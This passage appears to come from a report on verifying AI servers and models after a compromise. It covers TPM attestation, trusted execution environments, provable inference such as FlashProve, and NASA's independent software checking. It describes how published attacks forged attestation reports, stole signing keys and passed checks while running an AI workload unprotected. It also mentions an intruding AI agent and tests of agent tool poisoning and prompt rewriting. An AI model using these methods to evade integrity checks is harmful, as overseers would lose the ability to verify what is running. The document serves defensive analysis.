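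Even then, an explosion would not have been certain. Dragos notes that programmable safety controllers are only one layer of a plant's protection, and that an attacker who wants to cause physical damage must also find a place where no mechanical safeguard would prevent that damage. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in the pipe overcomes its spring, whatever the controllers report, and nobody can reprogram it over a network.

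## Measured boot and remote attestation of computers

Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is hard for an intruder to alter over a network. The first TPMs went into use in 2003, and Windows 11 requires one. The chip stores secret keys and has a few registers that hold measurements of the computer's software. Programs can use the chip only through a fixed set of commands, none of which lets them set a register to a value of their choice.

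The chip only keeps a summary of what the computer loaded as it started, and can't determine whether the computer is healthy. Later software can add to that summary but can't rewrite it. By contrast, attackers replaced the list of hashes in Ivanti's checker.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel loads everything else. In measured boot, each stage calculates the hash of the next one before running it and sends that hash, the measurement, to the TPM. The TPM then updates a register by this rule:

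new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The register returns to zero only when the computer restarts. The table shows three measurements of an AI server with a healthy kernel, and the same three with a kernel that an attacker has altered. The values are invented and shortened to four characters, while a common real hash has 64.

| Component measured | Its hash | Register, healthy server | Register, altered kernel |
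|---|---|---|---|
| None (restart) | – | 0000 | 0000 |
| Bootloader | 5b2e | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| Kernel | c318 (altered: a07d) | 7d05 | e26b |
| Program that runs the model | 0f9a | 48b1 | 15dc |

The same program runs the model in both cases, but the final values differ because each value depends on all the earlier ones.

Once the altered kernel is running, it controls the server and can send the TPM any measurement. To hide itself, it would need one that changes the register from e26b to 48b1. With a real hash, the only known way to find one is to guess, and at a trillion guesses a second that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Restarting the server resets the register to zero, but the bootloader then measures the altered kernel again.

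Nothing measures the first program that runs at boot. An attacker who replaced it could send the TPM the hashes of healthy components and then run different ones, so manufacturers try to put it where software can't change it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so the evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip and the component that sends it measurements.

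The kind of TPM a computer has also matters. Some are separate chips, and others are programs in the processor's firmware. A virtual TPM, common in cloud computing, depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. An intruder who controls the hypervisor may therefore control the TPM.

### Remote attestation

Suppose a company has repaired the server and must decide whether to give it the key that decrypts the model's weights. In the terms of RFC 9334, the internet document by Birkholz and colleagues, the server is the attester, a separate machine is the verifier, and the key store, which acts on the verdict, is the relying party. The exchange works as follows:

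1. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs this number together with its register values, using a secret key that stays inside the chip.
3. The server returns the signed report and an event log, which lists every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then recalculates the register value from the log and checks that it equals the signed one.
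5. The verifier compares each entry in the log with its reference values.

Without the random number, a compromised server could return a report that it had saved before the attack.

The event log is in ordinary memory, so the altered kernel can edit it, but this won't hide the alteration from the verifier. If the kernel replaces its own hash, a07d, with the healthy c318, the verifier's calculation will give 48b1, which doesn't match the 15dc that the TPM signed. If the kernel leaves the log alone, the verifier will find a07d, which isn't among its reference values.

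The verifier also has to know that the signature came from a real TPM. The manufacturer, which RFC 9334 calls the "endorser", gives each chip a unique key and vouches for that key with a certificate.

A compromised server could forward the verifier's challenge to an uncompromised server and return that server's answer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that evidence be tied to the machine it describes. A company can meet this requirement by recording which TPM key belongs to which server before any compromise occurs.

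RFC 9334 describes two ways for a relying party to get the verifier's verdict on a server. In the "passport" model, the server gets the verdict from the verifier, stores it and shows it to any relying party. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work, but a server may be compromised after it gets its verdict. After an incident, the background-check model is safer unless stored verdicts expire quickly.

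### What a valid report leaves open

Like any hash check, attestation can't reveal a flaw in approved software, such as a kernel bug that an attacker used to break in.

Changes made after the measurement don't appear in the report either. Measured boot would have missed the October attack on Ivanti's appliances, which changed program code only in memory. Attestation is most useful right after a restart, when there has been little time for unmeasured changes. An investigator can save the server's memory, then restart the server and request a report.

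A computer may load some things without measuring them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack by Takekoshi and colleagues on protected virtual machines. The host computer gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware and can contain small programs. Attestation did not cover these tables, so a malicious host could use them to insert code into the virtual machine's kernel. A model's weights are also data rather than a boot component, so an attestation report covers them only if a measured program hashes them.

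All of this assumes that the signing key is secret. Anyone with a copy can sign a false report that a computer is healthy, and the verifier can't distinguish it from a real one.

### Devices without a security chip

A verifier can try to check a small device that has no TPM, such as a cheap sensor, by timing its response. The verifier sends a random number, and the device calculates a checksum of its whole memory, reading it in an order that depends on the number. Malware on the device can give the right answer only by redirecting each read of an altered part to a saved clean copy, which takes extra time. If an uncompromised device takes 2 seconds to answer and the redirection adds 5%, the verifier has to detect a delay of a tenth of a second.

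Variable network delays can easily hide that much. An attacker can also pass the challenge to a faster computer that has a clean copy of the memory. If the check covers only the program memory, malware can move elsewhere, restore the original program while the check runs, and return afterwards. Malware can also make room for itself by compressing the original program.

The method requires an investigator to know exactly how fast the device is and to be sure that it gets no outside help. These conditions may be achievable for a sensor on a laboratory bench, but hardly for a server on the internet.

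### Protected environments in the processor

A TPM report covers everything the computer loaded at startup, including the host's operating system. Cloud customers would rather not depend on that operating system, because the cloud company's staff or an intruder may control it. Processor makers therefore offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), in which the processor encrypts the memory of a program or virtual machine and isolates it from the host. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

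The processor can also sign a report of what a protected environment contained when it started. This is useful after an incident because the report should still be trustworthy even if an intruder took over the host. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related case in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model only to a device whose protected environment passes attestation.

The signing keys therefore become a target, and an attacker who gets one doesn't need to break into the environment at all.

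### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted version.

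Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the first interposer, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. It works on DDR4, an older type of memory, and redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, who can then copy encrypted data or put old data back. In 2024 the same group had carried out a similar attack by making memory modules report twice their real capacity, and Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes. But Shen and Qin note that the check for duplicate addresses runs at startup. Battering RAM behaves normally until that check is over, and its makers told The Hacker News (2025) that it turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch".

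WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive device. Intel explains that it builds a kind of dictionary by matching encrypted values to the underlying data, which works when the data can take only a few values. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either device to target the secrets that SGX protects, including its attestation keys.

The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes an interposer that cost under $1,000 and that a hobbyist could build from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs access to the inside of the server, and control of its operating system to place the target data on the memory module fitted with the interposer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*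 (Schneier on Security, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes, presumably not counting the time to build the equipment.

Chuang and colleagues stole Intel's key by watching the processor sign a single report. The signing program uses a secret number, which it processes a few bits at a time by looking up each group of bits in a table. The interposer records the encrypted form of every entry as the program fills the table, then shows which entry the program uses at each step. The attacker can work out the secret number from these lookups, and anyone with that number and the signature can calculate the signing key.

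The key came from a computer that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel program that holds this key, so the researchers could forge reports for either technology that appeared to come from a protected environment on any processor. Because of this common-mode failure, a customer who used both technologies as a cross-check would have gained no protection.

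Chuang and colleagues also attacked an AI system: software that runs a language model's chat interface under the protection of TDX and Nvidia's equivalent for graphics processors. They forged the Intel report, which removed the link between evidence and machine that Birkholz and colleagues require. They then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running the work without any protection.

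AMD's newest server processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software to prevent attacks of this type. The researchers still extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine, because the interposer reads the data outside the processor.

### What the manufacturers replied

Intel said that physical attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection, and that it had said so in 2021. It didn't plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an integrity mode, available on newer Xeon processors, as additional protection against devices like Battering RAM that redirect addresses. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position on the later attack, which affects processors with that mode. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025),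 AMD said it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

This position is defensible for a company that rents servers from a well-guarded data centre and worries about intruders on the network. It is much less reassuring for a customer who chose a TEE to avoid trusting the building's owner. Chuang and colleagues found several cryptocurrency services in this situation, which let anyone join the network with a machine at home if it passed attestation.

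AMD doesn't apply its rule strictly either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that requires physical access, and AMD issued fixes for it while repeating that such attacks were out of scope. The difference may be that new firmware could fix that attack. According to *TEE Anchor*, fixing the encryption problem requires changing the processor hardware, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct existing processors with an update. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. It could also protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

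### Attacks that need only software

Attacks that need only software matter more for incidents like the one at Hugging Face than attacks that need physical access. An AI agent that has broken into a data centre's network could run a program, but it can't insert a circuit board into a memory slot unless it persuades somebody to help. Researchers published several software-only attacks in 2026.

An attack called Fabricked came from ETH Zurich in April. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host can misconfigure how AMD's processors route memory traffic during startup. The host can then read and change the memory of supposedly protected virtual machines, and forge their attestation reports. The researchers say the attack works every time.

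TechSpot reports two flaws in AMD's TPM code, either of which could let an attacker falsify attestation keys. The attacker needs privileged access to the computer, so TechSpot concludes that the flaws shouldn't be a significant risk to systems exposed only to the internet. But an investigator normally asks for attestation because someone may already have privileged access, and in that case the requirement does little to reduce the risk. Intel researchers found a problem in the TPM reference code, which many manufacturers can build on.

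The attack by Shen and Qin goes deepest because it reaches the root of trust. To follow it, one has to know how AMD protects its signing keys against old, flawed firmware. Each processor has a secret seed, fixed in the hardware. At startup, the processor hashes the seed repeatedly and derives the signing key from the result. The newer the firmware, the fewer times it hashes. In simplified form:

number of hashes = 255 − firmware version

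Version 20 of the firmware receives the seed hashed 235 times, and version 21 receives it hashed 234 times. Version 21 can calculate version 20's value by hashing once more, but version 20 would have to reverse a hash to get version 21's value. If attackers break version 20 and steal its key, AMD can release version 21, and verifiers can refuse reports signed with the older key. The scheme depends on the seed staying secret.

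Shen and Qin extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They began with a flaw, which AMD disclosed in 2021, that lets an attacker run custom firmware on the processor's security controller. The flaw is in a program that nobody can change after manufacture. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and must be able to rewrite its firmware storage, which is often possible over a network through the server's remote management controller.

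The seed is stored in 256 fuses, switches that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but not from setting them. Shen and Qin therefore set one fuse to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether its signing key had changed. The key changed only if the fuse had been at 0. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole seed. Their second method makes the processor accept malicious firmware with a high version number.

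With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the earlier flaw, which was already public. But AMD introduced keys tied to the firmware version to prevent a break-in through old firmware from doing lasting harm, and Shen and Qin showed that on Milan it still can. They tested only Milan, so the result doesn't show that later processors have the same weakness.

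### Making the evidence trustworthy again

How much work recovery takes depends on how deep the attacker got.

| What the attacker changed or learned | What makes reports usable again |
|---|---|
| A program on the disk | Reinstall it, restart and request a new report |
| Firmware, through a flaw that has a fix | Install the fix and reject reports from older versions |
| A signing key, but not the seed behind it | Revoke the key and issue a new one |
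| The seed fixed in the hardware | Replace the processor |
| Possibly the hardware itself | Inspect the machine and approve it individually |

When a flaw has a fix, the verifier needs updating as well as the server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which seems to deal with the Fabricked flaw, lists the minimum firmware version a verifier should accept (29 for Milan). If a verifier still accepts version 28, an attacker can run the old firmware and pass attestation. On Milan, however, an attacker who has extracted the seed can forge a report for version 29 too, so raising the minimum doesn't stop them.

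The company should then discard the server's earlier verdicts, including any stored passports, and request a report with a new random number. If the server could have forged its reports for a time, the company should also replace every secret it released because of those reports.

Malware may try to prevent the repair, as the malware on Ivanti's appliances did when it faked upgrades. To guard against malware that blocks restarts, Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer that runs in a protected environment such as a TPM. The timer forces the device to restart unless it regularly receives fresh, favourable attestation results.

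Revoking a key means putting it on a list of keys that verifiers refuse. This works well for a published key, but a thief who wants to forge reports will keep the theft secret. Intel's replies to the 2025 attacks don't mention revoking any keys. Verifiers can instead accept only keys from particular machines, so that a key stolen from any other machine is useless. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested this in RFC 9334 because of the risk of physical attacks, and proposed that organisations with many machines endorse their own.

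That suggestion has become more popular since the attacks. Intel now advises customers to find out how well a platform's owner protects it, and says that owners can identify their machines by certificate. Chuang and colleagues report that several services are introducing lists of approved processors or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, proposes that organisations endorse their own machines across different makes of TEE, arguing that it is unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

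These measures again require some of the trust in the owner that TEEs were meant to make unnecessary. An AI company checking whether an intruder or one of its own agents altered a server can reasonably rely on its own list of approved machines, provided the list is stored where neither could have changed it. If a regulator or customer doubts the company, someone outside the company has to inspect the machines and keep the list.

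## Proving which AI model is running

An attestation report shows which software a server loaded at startup, but people who rely on an AI service usually want to know which model produced a particular answer. An intruder may have replaced the weights, or the provider may have switched to a cheaper model, and the substitute's answers may be just as convincing. Outsiders can check in several ways, from hashing the weights file to requiring a mathematical proof that a specific model produced the answer.

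### Signed weights

A developer can make its model recognisable by publishing signed hashes of the model's files. An operator's software then checks the files against these hashes before loading the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a specification for such signatures.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) explains why this is harder for models than for ordinary programs. Companies keep fine-tuning and compressing their models, and every change requires a new signature. They may also attach an adapter, which a signature on the original file doesn't cover. Models are also large, and hashing a 100 GB model on a server's main processor can take several minutes.

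A Merkle tree reduces the computation needed for repeated checks. The software hashes the weights in small blocks, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. If a developer changes one block out of a million, the software recalculates only that block's hash and about 20 others.

Checking the model file, even quickly, leaves the same gap as Ivanti's checker, because the model runs from a copy in memory. The server's main processor normally hashes the weights before copying them to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. An intruder who controls the server can therefore alter the weights after the check, either during the transfer or in the GPU's memory.

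Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose closing this gap by having the GPU hash the copy it is about to run. They write that this reduces signing from minutes to seconds, which would make a check at every restart practical. They also claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because, by their own figures, a GPU reads its memory at a terabyte per second or more, so just reading a gigabyte could take a millisecond.

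The larger problem is that software on the server still controls the GPU, so an intruder could make the GPU hash a clean copy of the weights and run a different one. Spoczynski and Melara acknowledge that hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking depend on a forthcoming Intel technology that will extend protected environments to GPUs. Until then, the system is checking itself, as with Ivanti's checker.

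### Binding a test score to a model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use protected environments to solve a related problem. An auditor may have tested a model thoroughly, but customers can't tell whether the provider now runs that model or another one. Developers also don't want to hand their weights to auditors, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions and train a model to pass. The audit therefore takes place inside a protected virtual machine that neither side controls:

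1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The protected machine starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. It sends out an attestation of the image and the key, which shows the others what software will receive their data.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted so that only the protected machine can read them.
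4. The machine hashes the model, the test code and the data, then runs the tests. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated area from which malicious code in the model or the tests can't change the hashes.
5. The machine signs a statement that ties these hashes to a single score, and publishes it in a public log.

When a customer later uses the service, another protected machine loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the model's score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court to prove that the model driving the car during an accident had passed the audit.

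The test of the scheme ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's protected machines, which had no GPUs at the time. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Unprotected, 8 cores, same hourly price as the protected machine | 3.54 | $3.01 |
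| Unprotected GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares an unprotected processor with the GPU. Based on the prices in the table, the protected machine costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. It would also need about 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, which the GPU produces in eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

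Limited memory also forced them to compress the model's weights to four bits each. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while the uncompressed one on the GPU answered 58.9% correctly. The scheme lets a developer have the compressed version audited and then serve the full one, with an attestation proving that a protected machine made the compressed version from the full one. But a customer of the full model would still be relying on tests of a model that behaves differently.

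Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Anyone who stole a signing key, as researchers did with Intel's in 2025, could sign a false score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each customer can choose which result to believe. But the weights and test questions would then be on all of those machines, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

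### Checking an agent's tools and instructions

An agent with approved weights can still be compromised if someone has replaced one of its tools or rewritten its system prompt (its standing instructions). *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for organisations whose agents send each other requests. Each organisation records the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt in its agent's identity token. Whenever the agent sends a request, its host attaches a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

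Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation of universities whose agents handle student records. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with five wordings, five AI models and three repetitions of each, or 75 trials per attack. Three of the attacks changed something that the attestation check covers:

| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
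| A poisoned version replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without attestation, an attack failed only when the agent's model happened to refuse a harmful request. The swapped model did the job, so there was no refusal to serve as a warning. Across all 14 attacks, attestation raised the share stopped from 61% to 76%, and rules on how an agent may use its tools raised it to 84%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them.

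The perfect scores show that the check works as intended, but they don't measure how it would fare against an attacker who tried to evade it. The researchers changed exactly the items that the software compares, and a working comparison will always notice such a change. The simulation recognised a tool by its module and function names, for instance, so it would presumably have missed poisoned code that kept the old names. Some of the test models were commercial ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, whose weights outsiders can't hash, so the check can only compare their labels.

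The simulation also ran in a single process, so the program that measured the agent shared memory with the program that checked it. In a real deployment, the agent's own host would produce the report. Nguyen and Husain concede that the system can't detect false reports from a compromised host, which is the main worry after a break-in. It also doesn't detect instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads, because these don't change the system prompt. About half of these attacks succeeded, with or without attestation.

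Protected hardware could make the host's report more reliable. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs agents on protected AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. Omega combines measurements of the agent's program, model, adapters, prompts and tools into a single attested identity. Starting a protected machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds, so Omega puts many agents in one machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to keep them apart. It measures the shared platform once, and later reports cover only the parts that change.

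Omega assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after it passes the check. It isn't designed to defend against physical attacks or components that are compromised later.

### FlashProve

All of these methods depend on hardware or a host that an attacker might control. A cryptographic proof of the model's calculations avoids this dependence because the client can check the proof whichever machine produced it. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* lists MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare as collaborators.

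It may seem that a client could check a model's calculation only by repeating it, but checking can take much less work. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each letter stands for a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The client can instead pick a list r of 1,000 random numbers and check whether:

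A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides will agree only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. With numbers drawn from a range of two billion, the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

FlashProve needs more elaborate mathematics because the client doesn't have the weights and the proof must not reveal them. But it also relies on random questions to expose wrong arithmetic. In outline, a proof of this kind works as follows:

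1. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The provider runs a request through the model and commits to the intermediate results in the same way.
3. The provider's software calculates the random questions by hashing those commitments. The provider therefore can't see the questions before it has fixed the numbers they are about.
4. The provider answers the questions, and the answers form the proof.
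5. The client's software recalculates the questions and checks the answers against the published commitment, the request and the reply.

An intruder with full control of the server can't produce a valid proof for a different model unless the mathematics or the checking program has a flaw. But the client must get the commitment from a source other than the suspect service. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a client who accepts it only from the service has no independent way to identify the model.

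Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights to process each token. The table shows Anthropic's own measurements, as reported by Help Net Security and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one H100, a data-centre GPU | about 110 tokens per second |
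| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | about 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| One-time preparation | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | about 70 to 95 times |

vLLM is widely used software for running models. The comparison covers only the reading of prompts, as Ticong notes. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead relative to a complete conversation would probably be lower.

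This is much faster than some earlier work. According to Anthropic, the VerInf system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, more than 5,000 times as long per token. But the speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests. A full batch takes nearly four minutes at that rate, so a client might wait that long for a proof.

A provider could prove a random sample of its replies instead of every one. Suppose a compromised server sends 5% of requests to another model, and an auditor demands proofs for 100 replies chosen at random after the server has sent them. The chance that at least one comes from the wrong model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Sampling works against widespread substitution but would probably miss an attacker who altered only one customer's replies.

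### Exact integers and ordinary arithmetic

A proof of this kind establishes an exact relation between whole numbers. Deployed models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding makes results vary between runs, as it does in training. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model. Its default check also requires each output token to be the one with the highest score, whereas services often choose at random among likely tokens.

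Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve's integer model preferred a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the 6.8% rate, the two models' 100-token replies would match throughout only about once in 1,100 cases, assuming disagreements at different positions were unrelated.

Anthropic's own test fits this estimate. Its researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary inference with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. An honest provider running the approved model in the usual way would almost always fail a check that requires every token to match, so failing it is not evidence that anyone swapped the model. To avoid false alarms, either the provider has to serve the integer version or the client has to accept a looser test.

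FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token per request, the one that follows a given stretch of text. The proof doesn't check that earlier text, so it would miss a malicious command that an intruder had inserted there. An optional setting checks every token of a reply with no measurable loss of speed, but it also accepts tokens that the model didn't rank first, within limits that someone has to set. Ticong notes that passing this looser test doesn't show how the text was produced. Solberg adds that if somebody cuts a reply short, the remaining text also passes.

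Two other researchers propose different ways around the mismatch. Solberg's own system, Sable, defines an integer version of the model down to the last bit and relies on the provider serving exactly that version. Its proof covers every token of the reply, the point where the reply stops, and the random choice of tokens, which uses a random number the server can't pick. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. That is 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own software takes to compute the tokens.

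Serving an integer version of a model can change its output. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer version preferred the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The effect on usefulness may be smaller than this difference, because on two newer Qwen models the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU. Sable's proofs are also much larger than FlashProve's and reveal some information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the system suits models with published weights.

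Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to proving an integer stand-in at all, because it isn't what the provider runs. Song's proposal leaves the ordinary software alone and records its intermediate results. The provider then proves a random sample of the steps, each within a tolerance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random samples will catch it with this probability:

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

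If half the work were bad, ten samples would miss it about once in 1,000 attempts. Song still requires 105 samples from each of three groups, because a dishonest provider could secretly prepare an enormous number of proofs and send one whose samples happen to miss the bad work.

At these default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song chose the defaults to catch money-saving fraud, where a provider replaces or compresses the whole model, and states that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. It is therefore a poor fit for a security incident, because an intruder needs to change only a few tokens to make an agent run a harmful command. Song works alone. The largest model for which the paper reports a full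 proof of a response has only a few billion weights.

A company investigating its own servers already has the weights, so it can use a method that takes less computation than a proof. It can rerun suspicious requests on a clean machine, with a copy of the model from before the break-in, and compare the results. Song considers such methods effective when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used in the original run. One of them, TOPLOC, stores hashes of features from the model's activations so that a checker can make the comparison later while allowing for rounding differences. Proofs are mainly useful to outsiders who can't see the company's model.

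*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers also have their own reason to want verifiable inference, because it could reveal an insider tampering with a deployed model.

### The proof and the program

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, to show that honest FlashProve proofs pass, that false ones fail except with negligible probability, and that the proofs don't reveal the weights. These results apply to the Lean version of the protocol. Help Net Security reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions, and that the team doesn't promise they all agree.

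Two programs can check the proofs. One is written in Lean, and the team has proved that it accepts only statements the theorem covers, but it is slow. The other, meant for everyday use, is written in C++ and is faster but has no such guarantee. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but an attacker would look for an untested input that exploits a bug in the C++ program. A client could reduce this risk by using the C++ program routinely and the Lean program for disputed replies.

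The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee either. This matters less for integrity, because a faulty or malicious program still can't get a false proof past a correct checker, but it could leak the weights. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes to produce might reveal something about the weights, and left that risk out of this version.

Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude helped to optimise the system, which raises the question of whether an AI system should help build the tool for checking AI systems. Lean partly addresses this because it rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them. But it doesn't check whether a theorem expresses what the team meant, so a person still has to read the theorem statements. The team wrote them for human readers and published a tool to help people review them.

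FlashProve isn't ready for ordinary use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. According to Ticong, its code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

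### Faults that predate approval

Like a hash check, each of these methods compares the running model with an approved one, and this comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that the approved model already had. A FlashProve proof will pass even for a reply that the backdoor produced. Attestable Audits also runs tests on the model, but its tests are no better than other behavioural tests at finding an unknown trigger.

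An attacker who can't change a model in service without detection has a reason to attack earlier, during training or when someone records the commitment. After a break-in, a company should rely on a commitment recorded before the attack, because one calculated from the weights now on its disks may match the intruder's model.

Knowing which model wrote a reply can still narrow an investigation. Suppose a coding assistant has inserted a security hole, and the company obtains a proof for the tokens that contain it. If the proof passes a strict check against the old commitment, the approved model would have written those tokens itself, so investigators can examine its training data and the text it was given. If they later find a backdoor, they can use stored proofs or signed statements to identify which other replies came from the same model and need checking.

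## Independent checking in spaceflight and aviation

Proof that the approved model is running is useful only if the approval was sound. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have long used independent checks on flight software, because one flaw can kill everyone on board. Their checkers mostly look for honest mistakes rather than sabotage. But like anyone investigating a compromised AI system, they face the difficulty that the people who know the system best also built it and want it back in service.

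### How NASA came to check its software separately

A separate NASA programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, checks that the agency's most critical software meets its specification (verification) and does what its users need (validation). NASA set up the programme in 1993 and attributes its founding to recommendations by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and by the presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

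Software did not cause that accident, and nobody had reported it as a major problem in Shuttle operations. But in 1988 the Council and a committee of the House of Representatives objected that nobody independent was overseeing how NASA developed the software. NASA thought its procedures were sound, but it extended a contract with Intermetrics, a company that had no part in the Shuttle's software, to assess them.

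*Space Shuttle* (1991), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined what NASA had done about Intermetrics' recommendations and the Council's concerns. In the subtitle, GAO still recommended that NASA "implement independent oversight". The permanent programme existed by 1993, five years after the first objection. None of the critics could have ordered NASA to create it, because the Council gives advice, GAO reports to Congress, and Intermetrics was working for NASA.

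### Three kinds of independence

The National Academies' study of Shuttle software describes independence as the most misunderstood feature of this kind of checking. It defines independence as the checking team's freedom to work without interference, and divides it into several dimensions. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, lists three dimensions. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook from Jabatan Digital Negara based on the standard's 2012 edition, calls for all three "both in reality and perceptions".

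| Kind of independence | What the checker controls | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Its methods and tools | A bug in a shared test tool hides the same error from both sides |
| Managerial | What to examine, when and how | The developer steers the checker away from weak parts |
| Financial | Its budget | The developer cuts the money when the findings become awkward |

A checker can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in took no payment from OpenAI, but they used its model to read the transcripts and had to agree on their questions with the company.

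According to *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program*, a release from the agency's inspector general, the Office of the Chief Engineer decides each year which projects get independent checking, rather than leaving the choice to project managers. It bases the decision on how likely a failure is and how bad it could be. This makes the checkers independent of the project but not of NASA, and a launch date set by the agency's leaders puts pressure on both the checkers and the project.

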